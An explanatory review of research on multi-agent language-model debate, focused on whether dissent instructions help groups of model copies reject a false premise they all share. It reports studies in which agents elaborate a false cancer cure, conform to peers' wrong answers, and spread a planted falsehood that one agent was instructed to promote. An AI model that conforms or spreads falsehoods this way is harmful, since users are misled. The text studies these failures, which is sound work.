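# Debate and instructed dissent as ways to correct false premises shared by groups of language models

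## What is a shared false premise, and how is a group of models asked to debate it?

In multi-agent debate, several large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. Researchers proposed it as a way to reduce errors, since one model may catch another's mistake. It is a separate question whether debate helps when all of the models start from the same mistake, especially if that mistake is in the question they were given rather than in their own reasoning.

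Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, had five copies of one model discuss the claim that eating only lemons can cure all forms of cancer, which was presented as settled in the opening message. Copies of Google's gemini-2.5-flash kept explaining how the cure worked even when instructed to find fault with the group's view. Between them, they proposed alkalinity, acidity, a change in the body's "systemic environment", autophagy (cells breaking down and recycling their own parts) and some internal alteration. Alkalinity and acidity are chemical opposites, but every explanation still concluded that lemons cure cancer.

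A premise is a claim that a discussion takes as given and reasons from, while an answer is what the discussion arrives at. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a word problem about a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and asks how many gems there are. One agent answered 225, which is wrong, but the question is sound and has a right answer, 595. The question "How does eating only lemons cure cancer?" rests on a false premise, so no explanation it asks for can be right, and a good reply has to reject the question.

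Models often fail to notice a false premise, and how confident they seem in their answers is a poor guide to whether a question contains one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared 500 sound questions with 500 that rest on a false presupposition, all from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Detectors trained on signs of a model's confidence in its answer could barely separate the two sets, scoring between 0.50 and 0.58 across five models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking a model directly whether the questions were sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the sound questions an average soundness rating of 0.93 and the false-premise questions 0.84. Earlier work on health questions, reviewed in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), found that models agreed with a false claim more often when the question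 presupposed it more strongly.

An agent can mention a false claim without relying on it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread between agents, formally defines an agent as adopting a falsehood when its message uses the claim as a commitment or a premise, not when it merely repeats the words. For example, an agent that writes "no trial has shown that lemons cure cancer" repeats the claim that lemons cure cancer without adopting it.

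It also matters how many of the agents have gone wrong. In another example from Du and colleagues, three agents tackled a multiple-choice puzzle about numbers on the faces of a cube. Two picked wrong options and the third picked the right one; after one exchange all three had it right. Most of the group was in error, but the correction was already in the room. A *shared false premise* is a false claim that every agent in the group accepts or works from when the discussion begins, so that no agent's opening message contains the correction. (The definition says "accepts or works from" because a transcript often can't show which of the two is going on.)

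A shared false premise is also not quite the same as a wrong answer that all the agents give. Du and colleagues show arithmetic problems where every agent starts out wrong and the debate still reaches the right number. Those agents can redo the calculation from figures in the question, whereas in the lemon example the error is in the question itself.

### What the agents see

In most of this research, an agent is a language model together with the instructions and messages that a controlling program feeds it. This text is called the *prompt*. It usually has a fixed part (the "system prompt", which might assign a role) and a part that changes from one turn to the next. The model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so an agent can use only the parts of a discussion that the program pastes back into its prompt. When all the agents receive the same growing transcript, it is called the *shared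 history*.

In the lemon discussion, the shared history opens with the false claim, and each agent's reply is added to that history. By the third turn, an agent reads the claim plus ten messages, many of which may build on it.

A *collective* is a group of agents that read one another's messages and produce a joint answer or stance. It is homogeneous when all the agents are copies of one model. The copies' replies differ because a model picks each word partly at random, but the copies share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies containing 151 distinct debate set-ups. Of these set-ups, 81.5% used copies of a single model, and in 94.7% the agents could draw on messages from the current debate but had no store of messages from earlier debates.

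A *debate round* is one pass in which every agent reads what the others have written and replies. Set-ups differ on whether agents see each other's replies within a round. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares synchronous debate, in which all agents reply at once from the same material, with round-robin debate, in which they reply in order and the last speaker has read everyone else's replies. Arman's agents reply synchronously. An agent that speaks late in a round-robin has just read other agents endorsing the premise, so the order of speakers may itself cause conformity. Motger and colleagues found that studies of sequential debate seldom control for speaking order.

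### The debate procedure of 2023

Most later work is based on the procedure that Du and colleagues published in 2023. They ran it on gpt-3.5-turbo, mainly with three agents and two rounds. That model is now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure is still in use. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of debate among small models, takes its debate prompts from it. The gem problem, with just two agents, illustrates how the procedure works.

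1. Each agent answers alone, from a prompt that contains only the question. One agent reaches 225, the other 595.
2. The program collects the answers, reasoning included, and pastes them into a new prompt for each agent. In a large group, a model may condense them into a summary beforehand.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, using the others' solutions "as additional information" or, in another version of the prompt, "as additional advice". The agent that had said 225 now says 560: it has taken over the other agent's count of rubies and kept its own misreading of the emeralds. After one more exchange it says 595.
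4. Exchange and revision repeat for a set number of rounds, and the answer that most agents give at the end becomes the group's answer.

Du and colleagues themselves mostly describe agents converging on a common answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, wrote the closing majority vote into a formal version of the procedure. In their notation, slightly simplified, agent *i* produces its response in round *t* as

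gᵢ(t) ~ lᵢ( q, {gⱼ(t−1) : j ≠ i}, gᵢ(t−1) )

where lᵢ is the agent's language model, q is the question, the middle term holds the other agents' previous responses, and the last is the agent's own. (They number the independent answers as round 0. Du and colleagues' illustrations call the same step round 1, so "two rounds" can mean different amounts of debate in different papers.) The inputs are the question and what the agents have already written. No document or outside fact enters. If the question contains a falsehood and no first-round answer disputes it, then a correction has to come from some model producing, in a later round, an objection that it did not produce in the first.

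Debate improved accuracy on the problems Du and colleagues chose. On arithmetic expressions, accuracy was 67.0% for one agent, 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion, and 81.8% with debate. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. These questions had definite answers and contained no false premises, but two other observations bear more directly on premises. The agents were "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. When many copies of the model all gave the same answer to a factual question, the researchers found it very hard to persuade an agent to change it, and they suggested using ease of persuasion to gauge the model's confidence. If all the copies accept a false claim, though, the same stubbornness would make the error harder to correct.

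Peer debate of this kind differs from the debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* for supervising AI systems. In their version, two agents compete to persuade a human judge, who alone decides the winner. The debate succeeds if the judge reaches the right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that such debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker language-model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

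### Four ways of asking for criticism

The 2023 prompts tell agents to take others' answers into account but don't tell them to oppose those answers. Researchers have since added instructions that require opposition or at least encourage it. A *dissent instruction* is a prompt that tells one or more agents to find fault with the group's current view. Versions differ in which agents receive the instruction, how long it applies and whether an agent may decide it has no objection.

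The mildest instruction is a general request to critique, which every agent receives in every round and can follow without finding any fault. Wynn and colleagues prompt each debating agent to examine its own solution and those of the others. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a follow-up prompt in which each agent must judge whether the others offer stronger evidence or reasoning than it did, and then state whether it keeps or changes its answer.

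A permanent persona lasts for the whole discussion. The same study gives one agent the role of skeptic, who challenges weak reasoning and looks for inconsistencies, alongside an evidence reader, a verifier and a synthesizer. Arman tested a panel of five personas: a mainstream voice, a skeptical contrarian, an empiricist, roughly a historian, and a synthesizer. Personas usually shape how an agent argues and leave its conclusion open. For example, a skeptic who doubts the alkalinity story and prefers the acidity story is still fulfilling the role.

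A *devil's advocate* must argue against the group's view, whatever it thinks itself. Human committees have long used this role. *RedDebate* (2025), a system that uses debate to make model responses safer, includes a "Devil Agent", which is instructed to disagree with named agents "regardless of their correctness". This guarantees opposition, but the agent's disagreement gives no information about whether a claim is true, since it would have objected just as firmly to a true one.

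*Conditional dissent* is an instruction to disagree that applies only at certain turns. In Arman's experiment, a monitor measures how similar the agents' messages have become. When they grow too similar, the program posts a notice that the group is agreeing too quickly and that each agent must name one distinct flaw, blind spot or counterfactual. The notice ends "Dissent is mandatory for this turn." In other runs, the program posts the same notice at random turns. This is meant to disrupt a premature consensus without preventing a sound one from forming later. The forms of dissent can also overlap. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025), on medical diagnosis, describes a single dissenting "Catfish Agent" that asks gentle questions when the other agents converge on little evidence and challenges them more forcefully when they agree quickly and uncritically.

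All of these instructions target answers, reasoning or "the consensus", and none tells an agent to check whether the premise it was given is true. Some agents take "the consensus" to include the premise, but an agent can equally follow the instruction by disputing another agent's proposed mechanism.

### What a study can measure

Suppose a dissent instruction goes out and the discussion changes. Did it work? That depends on which of several things the researchers scored.

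Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer matches a key. It suits the questions about gems and cubes. For a question built on a false premise, the key needs an entry for rejecting the question, and many benchmarks have no such entry. A group can also reach a correct answer while still accepting the premise. If asked whether a patient on the lemon diet should still see an oncologist, the agents may say yes because they think the lemons will work better alongside treatment. A group can also reject the premise and still answer wrongly, for example by dropping the lemons and recommending a different useless cure.

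Agents can converge on something false, as *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) stresses, so their agreement is easy to count but can be mistaken for reliability. Each agent's restatement of a false claim may look to the others like further support. Du and colleagues had already seen agents settle on an incorrect answer and then confidently affirm it, citing its consistency with the other agents' answers.

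A dissent instruction most directly affects variety of wording. Researchers commonly measure this variety by passing each message through an encoder, a separate model that turns text into a list of numbers so that passages of similar meaning lie close together, and then checking how widely the messages scatter. The measure doesn't show which side each message takes. Five messages with rival theories of the lemon cure would be widely scattered even though all five accept that the cure works. In Arman's experiment, the messages of both models tested spread out after the instruction, but only one model rejected more premises.

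Stance on the premise has to be scored separately, by a judge that has been given the premise. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), the judge is given the false presupposition and the correct information, and scores each response 1 or 0 depending on whether it challenges the presupposition, openly or by implication, or carries on as if it were true. Arman's judge, a language model, gives the five agents a single score as a group, from −3 (the group strongly endorses the false premise) to +3 (it strongly rejects the premise and endorses the correction). Under that judge's instructions, five agents who defend the premise by five different mechanisms, as in the lemon case, still score −3. This pattern, in which agents make different arguments but all uphold the false claim, is *premise-preserving disagreement*.

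Even a careful stance score measures only what agents write to the group. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) put a false claim into group discussions and also collected each agent's private answer. Agents whose private answer was false hedged on the claim or ignored it in 58% of their turns, so someone reading only the public messages would have missed much of the claim's effect.

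## How does correcting a group differ from correcting one model?

A group can give up a false premise only if at least one agent objects to it, so it helps to know how often a single model objects when it works alone. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li et al., 2025) calls this skill *premise critique ability*. Each input consists of a set of premises and a question that rests on them, and it is flawed if the premises contain an error or a contradiction. A model shows premise critique ability on a flawed input if at least one passage in its output identifies a specific flaw and clearly explains it.

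In one example, a library has 50 books. Half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but a later sentence puts the German share at 20%. One reply uses the 10% figure and answers 20 Spanish books, without mentioning the contradiction. Another points out the contradiction, uses the later figure and answers 15. Only the reply that mentions the contradiction counts as a critique, although both give a number.

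Their benchmark has 1,200 mathematics problems, each in three versions. One is sound, one is flawed, and one is the flawed version with an instruction to check the premises for errors. GPT-4o flagged 11.0% of the flaws without the instruction and 57.4% with it. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the figures were 4.0% and 74.2%. DeepSeek-V3 had the best rate of the 15 models without the instruction, 40.5%, and reached 68.8% with it. Most of these models could find the flaws but seldom reported them unasked. Some reasoning models even noted an inconsistency in their working and left it out of their answer.

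Newer models do better, though not reliably. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, tested flawed requests for recommendations, such as a request for a book in type larger than 12 points when the catalogue doesn't record type size. Eleven models noticed the flaw in 51.5% of cases on average, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 60%. A model that noticed the flaw could usually explain it too, so noticing was the weak point. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, had 16 models turn questions into database queries. The best unprompted detection rate was 49.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol reached 41.7%. (All three benchmarks come from overlapping teams at Jilin University.)

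Lin and colleagues paired each of their 1,800 flawed questions with the sound question they had made it from, so their results also show whether stronger instructions lead models to reject sound questions. With no warning, the models detected 31.9% of the flaws on average. When the prompt mentioned that the question might contain errors, detection rose to 67.2%, and the models still judged 82.6% of the sound questions valid. When the prompt stated that the question did contain a flaw, detection rose to 93.1%, but the models accepted only 32.1% of the sound questions. Arman's notice that dissent is mandatory is similar to the last prompt in that it requires an objection whether or not one is warranted.

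Most of these flaws are visible in the input, such as conflicting figures or a missing table column. Nothing in the lemon prompt contradicts the lemon claim, so a model has to draw on what it learned in training. Arena, which publishes rankings of language models, tested a closer case with 100 nonsense questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The 88 model configurations clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score (it was also one of the three models that graded the replies), while GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and it lowered the score in several model families. Arena suggests this is because reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive.

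### More agents, more chances to object

A group should have an advantage over a single model, since five agents have five chances to notice a flaw. If each agent detects a flaw 31.9% of the time, the average unprompted rate in Lin and colleagues' tests, and the agents' failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the five objects is 1 − 0.681⁵, or about 85%. But the chance that three or more object, enough to win a majority vote, is only about 19%, which is lower than the rate for one agent alone. To do better, agents that noticed the flaw must persuade agents that didn't. The 85% estimate is also too high if the agents are copies of one model, because copies probably miss many of the same flaws.

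Arena's rankings include one comparison between a group and a single agent. A multi-agent version of xAI's Grok 4.20 rejected 67% of the nonsense questions, while the single-agent version rejected 56%. Arena doesn't explain how the agents interact or how much of the gain comes from extra computation.

Interaction can also lead agents into errors they would not have made alone. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, invented 540 false claims, each asserting that a named thing belongs to a category. When asked about the claims directly, ten models accepted between 0.0% and 9.1% of them. The researchers then placed six agents in a network for ten rounds and instructed one to promote a false claim. In each round, the agents read their neighbours' messages, searched a small simulated web and updated private notes.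 The promoter and any other agent that accepted the claim published supporting articles on that web.

By the last round, the five agents without the instruction accepted the claim between 33.7% and 96.0% of the time, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. GPT-5.5's acceptance rate rose from 2.6% alone to about 50% in a group, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 0.6% to about 40%.

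These numbers overstate the effect of peers alone. The agents also read fabricated articles about things no model could have seen in training, so some of the acceptance may have been a sensible response to bad evidence. Acceptance was lower where a model had more background knowledge to weigh against the claim. In the Qwen family, it averaged 98.1% for claims about commerce and 72.4% for claims about mathematics. The agents also did not start with a shared false premise, because five of the six had no commitment to the claim when the discussion began. Even so, a low acceptance rate in a solo test clearly did not guarantee a low rate in a group.

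### Would the agent have changed its answer anyway?

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' messages might have changed it without them. Its output is partly random, a request to reconsider suggests that something is wrong, and each extra round gives it more computation. A *reflection control* accounts for all three by having the agents answer again for the same number of rounds and from the same prompts, but without the other agents' messages. Any difference between the debate and the control must then come from those messages.

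Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used such a control to sort answer changes by their source. Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The researchers kept the questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 pairs of one copy and one question. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its original answer: with no information from the other copies, with their answers only, and with their answers and reasons.

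| What happened to the agent's answer | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed on re-asking, with no peers | 1,923 | 37.0% | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Survived re-asking, but moved to a peer's answer on seeing the peers' answers | 960 | 18.5% | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Survived both, but moved to a peer's answer on reading the peers' reasons | 487 | 9.4% | 146 | 166 | 175 |
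| Unchanged in all three conditions | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% | – | – | – |

Re-asking alone accounts for the largest group of changes. In 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs where the answer stayed the same after re-asking, the agent switched to a peer's answer when it saw only which answers its peers had chosen. Hao and colleagues call this "strict conformity", and it produced slightly more corrections than new errors. Seeing the peers' reasons changed another 487 answers, with roughly as many new errors as corrections.

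The wording of the request also matters. On a separate set of questions, a neutral instruction to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit invitation to reconsider changed 16.7%. The re-asking rate also varies by model, from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. A dissent instruction is partly an invitation to reconsider, so it would probably change some answers even if the agents never read one another's messages. Without a reflection control, researchers comparing answers before and after the instruction would attribute those changes to the debate.

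Exchanging reasons with peers made the group's majority vote no more accurate than re-asking each agent privately. The vote was right on 76.2% of the questions at the start and on 77.35% after either method, though the exchange used 57% more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Individual agents became slightly more accurate after reading reasons, but compared with private re-asking, the exchange corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others.

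Hao and colleagues studied only questions on which the first answers differed, which excluded any error shared by all five copies. Even so, 49.2% of the agents that started wrong and were still wrong when asked again had no peer with the right answer. The researchers then built artificial discussions and varied the number of correct peers. With no correct peer among four, as happens when every agent starts from the same false premise, the agent ended up right 5.6% of the time. One correct peer raised this to 14.0%, two to 61.2% and three to 89.2%.

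Agents that build on a false premise also give one another plausible but false reasons, such as the alkalinity story in the lemon discussion, and these can be persuasive. In cases chosen because GPT-4o was prone to abandon a right answer in them, GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no reason, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument written for that question. The rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were lower but also rose, from 20.0% to 37.2% and from 23.4% to 54.4%.

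### What three agreeing agents are worth

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, applied the reflection control to longer debates and a wider range of questions. Their benchmark has 2,400 questions, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, values, and safety. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. Only a minority bear on false premises. The benchmark includes 140 questions that test resistance to misconceptions ("Bats are blind") and 100 that a model should decline to answer because they rest on something false or leave out something essential ("when did the siege end"). The main results pool these with the other questions, so they describe debate in general.

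The debates involved three copies of one model, for three rounds on the full set of questions and twelve rounds on 600 of them. The researchers tested three open-weight models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B), whose internal states anyone can inspect. They first examined when an agent's new answer becomes fixed. They cut an agent off after it had read the round's messages but before it had written any reasoning, forced it to choose an option, and checked whether this choice matched the answer the agent went on to give.

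Among Qwen's answer changes, the two matched in 65.4% of cases in debate and 22.3% in reflection. The rates were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Replacing the agent's own reasoning with neutral filler text left Qwen's gap between debate and reflection about as wide, so the result doesn't depend on how much text comes before the forced choice. In many debate turns, then, the agent seems to settle on an answer when it reads its peers' responses, before it writes its argument. A transcript in which an agent explains at length why its peers convinced it may be a poor record of what changed its answer.

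The content of peers' messages does matter, however. In an experiment with Qwen, agents saw either only their peers' answers or only their peers' reasoning. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined shift in the agents' preferences towards their peers' answers.

The effects on the group were less encouraging. Compared with a simple majority vote on the first answers, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama. *Wrong consensus*, in which all agents end on the same wrong answer, was more common under debate than under reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama (19.2% of questions, up from 11.8%).

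Batra and colleagues summarise the loss of independence in a single number, the *effective number of independent voters*. They score each agent as right or wrong on each question and estimate the correlation ρ between the scores of agents in the same group. For three agents,

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The group counts as three voters if the agents' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if the agents are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average score of three correlated voters has (1 + 2ρ)/3 times the variance of one voter's score, and n_eff is the number of unrelated voters whose average would have the same variance.

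On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters (n_eff), depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. By the formula, these figures correspond to a correlation of 0.90 or more in debate and under 0.4 in reflection. Agreement among three agents after a long debate therefore gives hardly more assurance than one agent's answer. A low n_eff isn't bad in itself, since the answers of three agents that have all found the right one are also correlated.

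The case closest to a shared error is a question on which the first majority was wrong. On such questions, debate ended with all three agents giving that wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection. Communication made a wrong starting position more likely to become unanimous, at least in the agents' public answers. All three models are small, with 8 to 10 billion parameters by the researchers' count, and larger ones may behave differently.

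### Debate against private self-correction

If much of the improvement comes from asking each model again privately, a group might do better without exchanging answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with teams of ten copies of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether a longer prompt alone would affect the results. All teams answered questions from GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with awkwardly large numbers, and a selection of hard university-level questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

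| Test and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| University questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| University questions, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
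| University questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Self-correction, which needs no peers, scored higher than debate in all six comparisons, while debate used between two and three and a half times as many tokens. Both methods more than doubled Qwen's single-answer score on GSM-Hard. For Qwen and Ministral, debate was significantly worse than the best alternative on both tests, but the differences for Llama were too small to be statistically reliable. Every comparison except Qwen's on GSM-Hard used only 100 questions.

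The models failed in different ways. Qwen's agents agreed with one another more after debate than after self-correction (83.5% against 73.0% on GSM-Hard), which is consistent with conformity. Ministral's agents agreed less after debate on the same test. An agent with the right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time after reading its peers' arguments, and the team scored 20.7% even though at least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of the problems. That looks more like confusion than conformity. The set-up may have contributed, since each agent had to read nine arguments, each cut to 140 tokens.

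Reasoning models may be an exception. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) found that debate ended with more correct answers than private revision in all eleven reasoning-mode settings, and the difference was clear in seven. Whether peers improve the final answer therefore seems to depend on the model. But these comparisons used ordinary exam questions, and a better score on them doesn't show that a group would reject a question with a false premise.

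### What a correction has to do in a group

A false premise appears once in a single model's prompt, but in a group it recurs in every message that builds on it, because the procedure gives the models a shared history. Elaborating on the premise also creates a new problem, so Arman tests whether a group can revise a false framing it has already developed, rather than whether an isolated model recognises the claim as false.

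There is some direct evidence that accumulated history makes correction harder. *From Spark to Fire* found that late corrections became less effective at reversing an error as the shared context filled with it. Yu and colleagues removed the agent promoting the claim halfway through some discussions, but left its articles and the other agents' notes in place. Five rounds later, acceptance of the claim had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility, in either of the two small models tested.

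An agent's own earlier messages are part of this history, and they influence the agent more than its peers' messages do. Batra and colleagues labelled identical text as either a peer's opinion or the agent's own previous one. In all three models, the "own" label pulled the next answer further towards that text, and the effect was about 40 times as large as that of moving the text elsewhere in the prompt. This suggests that an agent that has already explained how lemons cure cancer is harder to correct than one that has only read the claim, though the experiment tested answers to questions and not the premises behind them.

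Agreement among agents is a second source of resistance to correction. Hao and colleagues' strict-conformity rate measures this directly by tracking how often agents that had kept their answer when asked again privately then gave it up after seeing their peers' answers. Whether the agents treated those answers as evidence or simply imitated them is less certain, but Batra and colleagues' work on source descriptions favours the first reading. A peer's stated track record on similar questions influenced agents more than its status as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description at all.

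It makes sense to weigh sources by reliability when they know different things. Five copies of one model that have all read the same false premise have no independent knowledge of it, so their agreement should count as almost no evidence for it. The studies measured how much weight agents give to a peer's answer. The claim that they give similar weight to a peer's acceptance of a premise is an inference.

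Correcting a group requires reaching more than one agent. In Hao and colleagues' artificial discussions, one correct peer among four helped little, and the large gain came with the second. In Yu and colleagues' study, agents with no defence accepted the planted claims 84.4% of the time. Adding articles that refuted the claim to the simulated web after the promoter had left reduced acceptance to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. The remedy most like a dissent instruction was a standing reminder to think independently and judge the evidence. Unlike the refutations, it contained no information about the claim, and it had the smallest effect of the three, reducing acceptance to 79.7%.

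Hao and colleagues found a similar limit when they prompted some agents to be more independent. They chose the one-fifth of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Those agents then adopted fewer wrong answers from their peers, but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

Even a correction that reaches the group may not last. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines errors that persist across a single handover between two agents, even though the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct them. The failures catalogued in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* include ignoring a correction, keeping the old framing after one, and adopting a correction but reversing it in a later round. Timing probably matters too. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, between 70% and 90% of groups did not change their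 answer again after the first exchange. That stability would help preserve a correction the group had already accepted, but a later correction would reach agents that had largely stopped changing their answers.

None of these measurements tracks a premise that every agent accepted from the start, so applying them to that case is again an inference, though the message counts in the shared history support it. Suppose one of the five agents in the lemon discussion writes that no diet cures cancer. In the next round, that agent reads four new messages that assume the cure works. Each of the other agents reads one objection and four messages that assume the cure works, including its own.

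## Why does debate tend to preserve an error that all agents share?

An agent in the lemon discussion that reads one objection to the cure and four endorsements of it has to give each message some weight. Two mathematical models of debate describe how simplified agents might do this. In both, exchanging messages does little to remove an error that the agents already share. The models also help identify what would have to change for debate to work.

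### Messages as evidence

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, assume that an agent first infers an idea and then puts it into words. They call the idea a *latent concept* because nobody observes it directly. In the lemon discussion, the two competing concepts are that the diet cures cancer and that it doesn't. An agent reads the question and the latest messages, estimates how probable each concept is, and writes a message based on those estimates.

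Their central assumption is that once an agent has inferred a concept θ, the question and the earlier messages have no further influence on what it writes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent's next message is z is then proportional to

Σ_θ [ P(z | θ) · P(x | θ) · P(θ) ] × [ P(z₁ | θ) · P(z₂ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ) ]

where x is the question, z₁ to zₙ are the group's latest messages, and all the probabilities are the agent's own estimates. The first bracket describes what the agent would write if it were alone. The second is the "skew caused by other agents": each message adds weight to the concepts that would make such a message likely.

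An example with invented numbers shows how strong the skew can be. Suppose the prompt alone leaves an agent at odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the cure, and each explanation of the cure is twice as likely under the false concept as under the true one. Five explanations multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, which makes them 48 to 1 and raises the agent's confidence in the cure from 60% to 98%. The formula counts the five messages as separate observations, but they all came from copies that had read the same prompt, so they are closer to one observation repeated five times.

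Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar messages grows, an agent's next message comes to depend only on the concept those messages favour. The weight of every other concept includes a factor below 1 raised to the power of that number, so it shrinks towards zero. The minority's messages and the question itself therefore lose their influence on the agent's next message.

They also prove that in a group of identical agents, a round of debate becomes less likely to change the leading concept as the group grows. Their written proof shows only that the agents in a very large group all infer the same concept within a round. The remaining step is short, since many messages written from one concept will normally lead agents to infer that concept again. Both theorems describe what happens as numbers grow without limit, so they don't show what happens with five agents, though five messages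 were enough in the example above.

In the paper's definition, an agent has a *misconception* if it treats a false concept as a better explanation of more than half of the questions than the true concept that generated them. As more agents share the same misconception, the expected proportion of correct answers at the end of the debate falls. A shared false premise is the extreme case, in which every agent has the misconception. The theorem implies that such a group has lower expected accuracy than groups in which fewer agents have the misconception, but it doesn't show that the group can never recover.

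Estornell and Liu give the example of a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads". The models correctly connect the song with West Virginia, but they all treat West Virginia and Virginia as the same place and so answer incorrectly. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding more models would help in such cases, because different models learn from much the same data.

Their experiments broadly support this account. When they planted a chosen answer in some of eleven responses, models were more likely to repeat it the more copies there were. Debate also helped less when the opening responses were more alike on three of four tests. The exception was arithmetic, where their measure of similarity works poorly. They tested GPT-3.5, two small Llama models and Mistral 7B, which are all now old.

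### Three repairs, and what they need

Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the procedure. *Diversity pruning* passes on only the messages that differ most from one another. *Quality pruning* passes on only those closest to the question. Since nobody can observe the concepts, both methods use an encoder to measure similarity, as in the measurements of variety described earlier. *Misconception refutation* has a model list the errors in each message and then correct them with as few changes as possible.

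The proofs that diversity pruning, misconception refutation and quality pruning improve debate rely on conditions that can fail when every agent shares a false premise. Diversity pruning works because agents with the same misconception write similar messages, so pruning favours agents without it, but there are no such agents when all of them share the misconception. The proof for misconception refutation assumes that the corrected message is closer to the truth than the original, but a model that believes lemons cure cancer may "correct" a message without changing that claim. Quality pruning, which favours messages close to the question, could even make matters worse, since an explanation of how lemons cure cancer is probably closer to the question than a reply that no diet does.

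The table shows the percentage of correct answers from groups of six copies after ten rounds. TruthfulQA tests resistance to popular falsehoods, and MMLU is a set of exam questions. The margins of error are about 3 points on TruthfulQA and 1.5 on MMLU.

| Test and model | One model | Ordinary debate | Refutation only | Diversity pruning only | Quality pruning only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
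| TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 | 61 | 63 | 65 | 58 | 62 | 69 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3 8B | 53 | 55 | 55 | 53 | 54 | 55 |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B | 48 | 51 | 53 | 49 | 47 | 53 |
| MMLU, GPT-3.5 | 73 | 74 | 75 | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 66 | 65 | 66 | 58 | 62 | 66 |

In these rows, varying the messages more, with no other change, never did better than ordinary debate, and for Mistral on MMLU it did clearly worse than a single model. Refutation alone matched or slightly beat debate each time. Most of the differences are small, but they suggest that variety helps mainly when another part of the procedure separates good messages from bad ones.

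### Beliefs that stay the same on average

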